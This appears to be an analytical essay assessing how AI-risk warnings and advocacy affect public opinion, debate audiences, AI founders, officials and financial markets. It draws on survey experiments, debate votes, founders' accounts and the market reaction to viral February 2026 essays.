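The Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, campaigns to make the public care about AI risk, and it wanted to know which messages would make people act. Its researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which was most likely and which was least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Each person did this 15 times. The researchers made people choose because they might otherwise have rated every message as important.

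Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and it ranked fourth even among people aged 18 to 24, who liked it better than others did.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons: reminders of death make people defensive, people underestimate exponential growth, and they pay more attention to things that touch their own lives than to events with no precedent. These effects are known from other subjects, but the test didn't check whether any of them was at work here. The claim about defensiveness fits poorly with the Harvard results, since people who went to hear that everyone might die mostly kept their opinions or came to agree more. But people who can't bear the subject wouldn't have attended.

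The ranking measures preference, not persuasion, so a message that finished last may still have changed some minds. Any ranking also puts some message last, and three messages are a small sample of what anyone might say about extinction. The winning theme has a weakness too, because people in Seismic's focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely connected the danger to politics. Trippenbach and colleagues want to prevent catastrophe, so they have no obvious motive for finding that talk of catastrophe falls flat, which makes the result more credible.

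Critics such as Bender and Hanna fear that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three experiments, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. They published their hypotheses before collecting the data. Each group read five headlines with opening lines about one topic: AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

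The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people care less about present harms:

- In the first experiment, belief that AI could cause present harms went *up*, by 0.18 points on the five-point scale.
- In the second, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, this just missed the usual threshold for significance.
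- In the third and largest, which repeated the earlier measures, headlines about extinction had no reliable effect on concern about present harms.

Only the second result favours the critics, and it failed to replicate. People in every group thought the present harms were more likely than the catastrophic ones. People who read that AI may kill everyone seem to become a little more suspicious of AI in general, as many of Brodeur and colleagues' readers did when they read about the electricity bill.

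The experiment addresses a narrower question than the critics raise, though. Bender and Hanna worry mainly about how companies, officials and funders use their money and time, which are limited in a way that a survey respondent's concern isn't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)*, a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves the question open for institutions. Reading five headlines also takes only a few minutes, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a newspaper runs such stories for a year and has less room for others.

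### When critics answer back

Public debates let an audience hear each side's strongest case from people who believe it. The best-known debate on this subject took place on 22 June 2023, a few weeks after the extinction statement, on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, whose institute had published the pause letter, argued for the motion. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

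In Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), audience support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards, while opposition rose from 33% to 36%. The critics won because the side that gains ground wins, although most of the audience still sided with the advocates.

The result is even weaker than it looks. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023), the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email, and nobody outside knows how many people replied. The first figure to circulate was 61% in favour. If 1,000 people had replied and they were a random sample of the audience, the margin of error would have been about three points, as large as the whole swing. The people who replied were probably not a random sample.

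The vote totals show only a net shift of 3 percentage points toward the critics, so they don't support the statement by Munk Debates (2023) that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. The totals would be the same if 15% of the audience had moved to the critics and 12% to the advocates. At the start, 92% had said they were open to changing their minds, and the published figures can't show whether many of them did. Kestin and Soares matched each person's two answers, so they could report 29 moves in one direction and 6 in the other.

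Von Wendt, who thinks the danger is real, had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily and tried to work out why they hadn't. He suggests, though he calls the idea highly speculative, that the critics benefited from disagreeing with each other. LeCun expected superintelligence to come and people to keep it under control, while Mitchell thought it was nowhere in sight, so LeCun could seem like the moderate. The critics also made familiar points, such as that people have always been afraid of new technology, whereas the advocates had to explain unfamiliar ideas in six-minute speeches. A reader who replied to von Wendt thought the critics had simply argued better, but reported moving slightly towards Bengio.

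An earlier debate produced a far larger swing, this time against optimism. In March 2016 the American series Intelligence Squared debated the motion "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence". The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the writer Andrew Keen supported it, and the sociologist James Hughes and the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, both transhumanists, opposed it. Matsakis (2016) reports in *How to Turn NPR Fans Into Artificial Intelligence Cynics* that 30% of the audience supported the motion at the start, 41% opposed it and 29% were undecided. By the end 59% supported it, a gain of 29 points for the critics.

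That gain is exactly as large as the group of undecided people. All of them may have gone to the critics, and nobody who began by trusting AI may have changed sides, but the votes don't show whether this happened. The motion's wording may also have inflated the swing. A spectator writing for IEET, a technology think tank Hughes has long worked with, remembered the double negative confusing people, since someone who distrusted AI had to vote *for* a motion that began with "Don't". Some may have voted the wrong way at first and corrected themselves later.

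Audiences can manipulate a debate vote even when the question is clear. The Soho Forum, a debating series run by Gene Epstein, counts only people who vote both before and after a debate, which excludes latecomers and early leavers. But in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, Epstein concedes that determined supporters of one side can still vote against it at the start and for it at the end, which adds to its gain without any change of opinion.

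Critics gained ground in both debates, against advocates who warned about AI in one and advocates who were hopeful about it in the other. Two debates are too few to establish that critics have an advantage, and the speakers, motions and audiences had little in common. The pattern is consistent with the AI Impacts round in which written counterarguments lowered most estimates. If it holds up, one reason might be that an advocate must make a whole series of claims believable, while a critic only has to cast doubt on one of them.

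### How large are the changes, and do they last?

The Harvard talk and the Observatory's articles and videos each raised the average estimate of catastrophe by six to seven points. Neither study had a control group, so part of the increase probably came from politeness and from being asked twice. The AI Impacts arguments, presented without a speaker or pictures, raised the average by 1.3 points. These averages include everyone who saw the message. In the Harvard study and the main AI Impacts round, the two that counted unchanged estimates, more than 60% of participants did not change theirs.

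The changes found in the randomized experiments are closer in size once their different scales are taken into account. Hoes and Gilardi found a change of a quarter of a point, which is about 6% of the length of their scale. Brodeur and colleagues found changes of 20 to 30 points, which are 10 to 15% of theirs. People had the least settled opinions about electricity use, and one short text changed those opinions the most.

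Almost nothing is known about what happens a month later. The Existential Risk Observatory did not follow up with its participants, and relied on earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect tends to persist. Field and AI Impacts also questioned people in a single sitting. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares kept the poll anonymous, which probably made the answers more honest but made it hard to find the same people again. If half of the Harvard rise lasted, worry among those 89 people would be about three points above its starting level of 50%.

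People also hear other arguments afterward. A member of the Harvard audience who later read Marcus, or a good hostile review of the book, would be in the position of AI Impacts' first 40 readers, most of whom lowered their estimates when an argument came with objections. Repeated warnings could instead raise estimates, if each added a little to the effect of the last.

The Harvard table suggests a reason to doubt that another warning would add much. The people who moved most had heard little about the subject, while those who had heard a great deal moved by three points on average. Each warning leaves fewer people who are new to the subject, and after the widely followed warnings of September 2026, most of the public had already heard the argument.

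## Do advocates influence builders, investors and officials more than the public?

The participants in these experiments could not fund an AI company or write a law. An advocate who persuades a few people who can might matter more than one who shifts a national poll. Moving American opinion by three points means convincing about eight million adults, while the founders of DeepMind needed only a few investors.

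Powerful people often say they have read an advocate's work, so that is easy to establish. It is harder to know whether they believed it, and harder still to know whether it led them to do anything they would not have done anyway. Stories about influence often leave out both questions and assume that the reading led to the action.

### What the founders remember

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, has given the clearest first-hand account of such influence. He told TIME that he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* more than two decades ago, while working as a software engineer, and then predicted a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He has not changed his mind since. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* dates the reading to 2001 and quotes Legg as saying he "came to believe as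 true" that computing power and the quantity of data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades.

Legg read Kurzweil's work and believed a good part of it. Legg mentions the trends in computing and data, which held up, but not the brain scanning that Kurzweil thought engineers would need.

Records from the time confirm Legg's forecast but not where he got it. He gave the 2028 date in a LessWrong interview in 2011, and that December he wrote that he was again leaving his prediction unchanged. Hassabis remembers Legg's blog posts on the subject, and says in an interview transcribed by Versolexis that "everyone thought AI was a dead end" in 2010. The main evidence for the effect of Kurzweil's book is still Legg's own memory.

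Yudkowsky's part in DeepMind's history was more practical. Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel had helped his institute start the Singularity Summit, where Hassabis spoke in San Francisco in August 2010. An account carried by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, describes Hassabis stalling mid-sentence before he said he wanted to build AGI. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, records that Thiel funded the conference and that Hassabis met him there and secured his backing.

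Thiel's investment is a concrete decision, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's arguments persuaded him. Thiel was already funding the conference, so he was interested in the subject before Hassabis arrived. Yudkowsky helped bring an investor and a founder together at a time when few investors would have listened.

Such stories also get exaggerated as people repeat them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who fears that AI could destroy humanity, corrected a claim that he and Thiel had funded DeepMind from the start. Tallinn's fund did not invest in the first round, but it joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

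Google's hiring of Kurzweil in December 2012 looks like the strongest case, because Larry Page, then the company's chief executive, recruited him personally. Kurzweil has said that he took the ideas in his book *How to Create a Mind* to Page, hoping to start a company, and that Page persuaded him to pursue them at Google. But Kurzweil had spent decades building machines that recognised speech and read text aloud, and Google could have hired him to work on language understanding without believing in the Singularity. His forecasts also did not set the company's technical direction. The researchers who published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, worked in other groups at Google.

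Some builders still recommend Kurzweil. Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, and Vint Cerf, a Google executive and internet pioneer, both wrote cover blurbs for his book *The Singularity is Nearer*. Cerf's seven-word blurb advises people curious about the future to read it. Publishers collect blurbs from colleagues and friends, so these are weak evidence that Kurzweil changed either man's plans.

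### A warning that may have sped up the work

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many of the field's founders in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when the idea was far outside respectable opinion, and played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

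Altman may have exaggerated the compliment to tease Yudkowsky, who was by then among OpenAI's fiercest opponents. Altman's writing from 2015, before OpenAI existed, is better evidence. In the essay where he called superintelligence humanity's greatest threat, he also recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. That May, he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The email came out years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

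Altman had read the warnings, and the email suggests he believed at least that the technology was coming and would matter enormously. He decided to do the opposite of what Yudkowsky now asks for. Anyone who thinks a dangerous machine is inevitable and distrusts the people closest to building it has a reason to join the race. A warning gives people both beliefs unless it also convinces them that everyone can stop.

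Yudkowsky's history made this easier. He co-founded his institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligence sooner and only later came to see it as dangerous, so some of his early readers first knew him as an optimist about superintelligence. He blames Musk, saying the launch of OpenAI wrecked the growing cooperation among people working on AI.

Some people who share Yudkowsky's fears argue that the outcome could have been worse without DeepMind and OpenAI, because the leading laboratories might have developed inside finance or big technology companies, under managers who had never thought about the danger. That may be true, but Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and Microsoft became OpenAI's main backer, so concerned founders did not keep the work out of big technology companies.

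Builders have less to learn from warnings written today. Kokotajlo has talked to researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind about *AI 2027*, and *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* reports that the scenario seems less wild to them than to the public. They already expected much of what he described.

### A vice president and a prime minister

Rodriguez and Cox, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, say millions of people have read *AI 2027* and name one of them, the American vice president, J. D. Vance. In May 2025 Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times, who had interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Vance is the most prominent official known to have said he read it.

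Kokotajlo meant *AI 2027* as a warning against racing China, but Vance does not seem to have taken it that way. When Douthat asked about a pause, Vance worried that China would not pause too. Other readers have also treated the scenario as a story about beating China, which is an easy reading because China steals the leading American model in it.

In February 2025, two months before the scenario *AI 2027* came out, Vance had already told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That July, the administration published its AI plan under the title "Winning the Race". More than a year after Vance read the scenario, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his ideas about AI would turn into policy. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told the magazine that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on work.

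Britain's policy changed more, but not because of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's widely remembered interview with Musk. The two spoke on a stage in London for about 50 minutes on 2 November 2023, at the end of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Musk said a time would come when nobody needed a job. Reporters in the room could not ask questions, and some commentators thought Sunak behaved more like an admirer than a head of government.

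A few days earlier, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and academics had signed a letter complaining that the summit shut out the workers and communities AI affected most, and that it concentrated on remote existential risks at the expense of present ones. Their complaint has some merit, since a government has time for only so many meetings. In May Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together in Downing Street, and his office's statement afterwards mentioned existential threats.

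Britain made its main decisions before Musk's interview, so the interview can't have caused them. Sunak's government had announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and the summit in June. It chose the investor Ian Hogarth to run the taskforce shortly after he published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". In a speech on 26 October, Sunak quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and announced a permanent institute to test AI models.

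Advocates as a group had thus supplied the words of Prime Minister Sunak's speech and the head of a government body, but they changed only some of his decisions. In the same speech, Sunak said that people need not lose sleep over the danger and that Britain would not rush to regulate. He also had his own reasons for holding a summit, since Britain wanted to show that it could still lead on something after leaving the European Union. ChatGPT, which millions of voters were using, would have brought AI to his attention in any case.

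### Two viral essays in February 2026

Matt Shumer, who runs a company that sells an AI writing tool, published an essay called "Something Big Is Happening" on X on about 10 February 2026. He compared the moment to February 2020, when most Americans did not yet see how much Covid would affect them. He wrote that AI would soon disrupt office work on a larger scale, and permanently. He advised readers to start using AI seriously and to get their finances in order. The Free Press quotes his claim that "this might be the most important year of your career".

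Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reported early on that the essay had 33 million views and 53,000 likes, or roughly one like for every 600 views. By the end of the month, Fortune (2026) put the views at 85 million. But X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, whether or not they read it, and it can count the same person more than once.

The editor Jeffrey Bilbro, quoted by Mediaite, called Shumer's piece "AI-generated word salad" from someone with a vested interest in hype. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed with Shumer that AI can finish long, complex tasks at record speed, but thought his tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

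No pollster seems to have measured opinion just before and after the essay appeared. The closest evidence is Pew's June 2026 survey, in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was still within two points of its 2023 level. The essay's tens of millions of views had no visible effect on that share.

On Sunday 22 February Citrini Research, which publishes the most popular finance newsletter on Substack, released "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, wrote it with the investor Alap Shah as a fictional memo from June 2028. In it, unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38%.

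Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* begins by calling itself "a scenario, not a prediction". In it, AI agents replace programmers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies spend the savings on more AI, which replaces more people. Those who lose their jobs spend less and stop paying their mortgages. Software companies default on their loans because customers can build their own programs.

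The S&P 500 fell 1% that Monday. Literary Hub's *This week, the stock market lost $200 billion over a short story* attributed the fall entirely to the essay. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously described the dip as possibly the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

### What moved share prices?

Investors had other news to react to that Monday. The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs the previous Friday, and he had then raised a new global tariff from 10% to 15%. The European Union had reportedly paused its approval of a trade deal. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) mentioned the tariffs before AI, while Reuters' *Wall Street ends sharply lower amid AI displacement fears* attributed the fall to both. Anthropic had also announced that Claude could modernise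 programs written in COBOL, an old computer language many banks still depend on.

The detailed list of price changes in *Stock Market Update* (2026) helps to separate these causes, because each should have hurt different companies.

| Shares | Change on 23 February | Likeliest cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Williams-Sonoma, lululemon | −6.0%, −4.9% | Tariffs, since both rely on imports |
| IBM | −13.1% | Anthropic's COBOL news |
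| A fund of software companies | −4.7% | Older fears about AI, perhaps sharpened by the essay |
| KKR, a private-equity firm | −8.9% | Its software holdings, and trouble at another lender the week before |
| American Express, Capital One | −7.2%, −8.8% | The essay |

The fall in card companies' shares is the best evidence that Citrini's essay moved prices. They fell seven or eight times as far as the market, which tariffs do not explain. *Stock Market Update* attributed the drop to fears that AI would slow spending by high earners, a step in Citrini's story. Financial Express' *Who is Alap Shah?* adds another link, Shah's idea that AI agents will pay for things directly and avoid card fees. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, found that shares in many of the companies named in the essay fell sharply.

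Software shares are much weaker evidence. *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026), from BIS, the bank for central banks, reports that software companies lost almost 30% of their value between October 2025 and February 2026. Monday's fall was about an eighth of that. FTSE Russell, which compiles share indexes, was already describing investors' worries about AI disruption in the first week of February, before either essay came out. Pringle's *Trillion-dollar AI market wipeout* (2026) explained the losses six days before Citrini published.

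It is also hard to tell how much Shumer's essay influenced investors. The S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 12 February, two days after the essay, as investors sold companies they expected AI to hurt, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune. But the selling had begun before the essay was published.

The effects of two events on the same day are hard to separate in market data. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an academic study, examined 31 companies around 24 February, using seven large software and internet firms as a benchmark. Over three trading days, companies that maintain old computer systems did 6.4% worse than the benchmark on average, and banks, insurers and payment firms did 2.6% worse. The study attributes both results to Anthropic's COBOL news. But when its window starts on the 24th instead of the 23rd, the gap for the first group shrinks to 0.9% and the second group does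 slightly better than the benchmark. Almost the whole effect came on Monday the 23rd, the first trading day after Citrini's essay. Cheaper modernisation should also help banks, so their fall suggests that investors were reacting to something else.

Other market moves are just as hard to attribute to a single cause. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) studied two releases of Chinese AI models and found substantial unrelated news in both periods. It also found that although DeepSeek released its model on 20 January 2025, prices moved mainly from the 24th to the 27th, after other people's analyses had circulated. Investors apparently sometimes need others to explain what a development means, which makes it more plausible that an essay with no new facts could influence them.

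Even if the essay caused the whole 1% fall, investors need not have believed much of it. Citrini's imagined crash took 38% off the index, so the index would have fallen 1% if investors had raised their estimate of that crash's probability by less than three percentage points. Some sellers may not have believed the essay at all, since a trader who expects others to panic has good reason to sell first. Citrini holds that "narratives drive markets more than any other factor", according to Literary Hub.

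Shah told Bloomberg that the reaction was larger than he had expected, and van Geelen said he would not have released the essay for free if he had foreseen it. Shah also used the attention to suggest that governments tax windfall gains from AI, and he predicted that AI could cut white-collar employment by 5% by August 2027.

### How the critics answered Citrini

Economists replied within days. Tyler Cowen called the scenario "incorrect right off the bat" and Noah Smith called it a scary bedtime story, according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026). Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, described it as "an interesting piece of science fiction". His reply shows that the newsletter essay had reached the White House, though it did not persuade him.

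The fullest rebuttal came from Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. Lichtenberg (2026) summarises his case in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Flight pointed out that advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before, whereas such jobs collapse in the scenario. He also argued that the spiral would limit itself, because replacing office workers on that scale would take vastly more computing power. The extra demand would raise its price, and companies would stop replacing people once computing cost more than the workers did.

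Flight's other objection is about demand. If AI makes goods cheaper, consumers can buy more with the same money, and the owners of AI companies will spend, invest or pay tax on their profits. Total spending would collapse only if workers' income disappeared and the owners spent nothing. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, agreed, and could think of no case in which new technology had caused a recession while it was still displacing an industry. Streaming wiped out video rental shops within a few years without causing a recession. He allowed one exception, in which the people who lose from AI might be deep in debt and have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. Citrini's story about mortgages and software loans is a version of this, but Krugman saw no evidence for it.

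The essay had partial defenders. The analyst Paul Kedrosky suggested to the Financial Times that AI might repeat the "Engels' pause", the decades of early British industrialisation in which output per person rose while wages stagnated. Such a pause could hurt workers badly without a crash. Reuters' *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (2026) quotes the fund manager Nick Ferres, who would take the essay "seriously, not literally".

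Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which he said panicked thousands of Americans who were already anxious about the economy and the threat of war. He thought tariffs and a possible attack on Iran had made investors similarly anxious. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that few people heard the broadcast, fewer panicked, and newspapers inflated the story. If they are right, the comparison also shows that an exaggerated story about a gullible audience can spread as easily as the fiction itself.

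Officials may affect investors more regularly than essayists do. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) found that peaks in news about AI's risks mostly follow government and company policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. An advocate who persuades an official could therefore affect the markets without writing a viral essay.

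### Would it have happened anyway?

Founders' memories are a biased sample. Because DeepMind succeeded, reporters ask Legg what he read, but they don't ask the other software engineers who read the same book and kept writing software, or the founders whose AI companies failed. The story also flatters the person telling it, because believing in 2001 what most people noticed in 2023 looks like foresight.

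Legg could have found Kurzweil's main idea elsewhere. In 1988 Hans Moravec had based his forecasts of human-level machines on the growth of computing power, and in 1993 Vernor Vinge had given a range of dates that includes 2028. But Kurzweil's book was much easier to come across, so it may have reached Legg some years before another source would have.

Much of the technical progress in AI came from people the advocates had not influenced. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, and technology companies began to compete for researchers who could build such networks. Google bought the three men's start-up the next year. Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1970s but did not begin to warn the public about superintelligence until 2023.

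Somebody would therefore probably have built powerful AI without Kurzweil or Yudkowsky, but the two could still have affected who built it and when. In 2010 hardly anyone would fund a company whose aim was AGI, so a conference that introduced its founder to a willing billionaire was hard to replace. By 2014 large companies were bidding for such laboratories.

By February 2026 the heads of AI companies were themselves forecasting mass job losses, so one more warning was easy to replace. If Shumer and Citrini had written nothing, Anthropic would still have announced its COBOL news, Trump would still have raised his tariffs, and software shares would probably have kept falling. Shares in American Express and Capital One would probably have done better that Monday.
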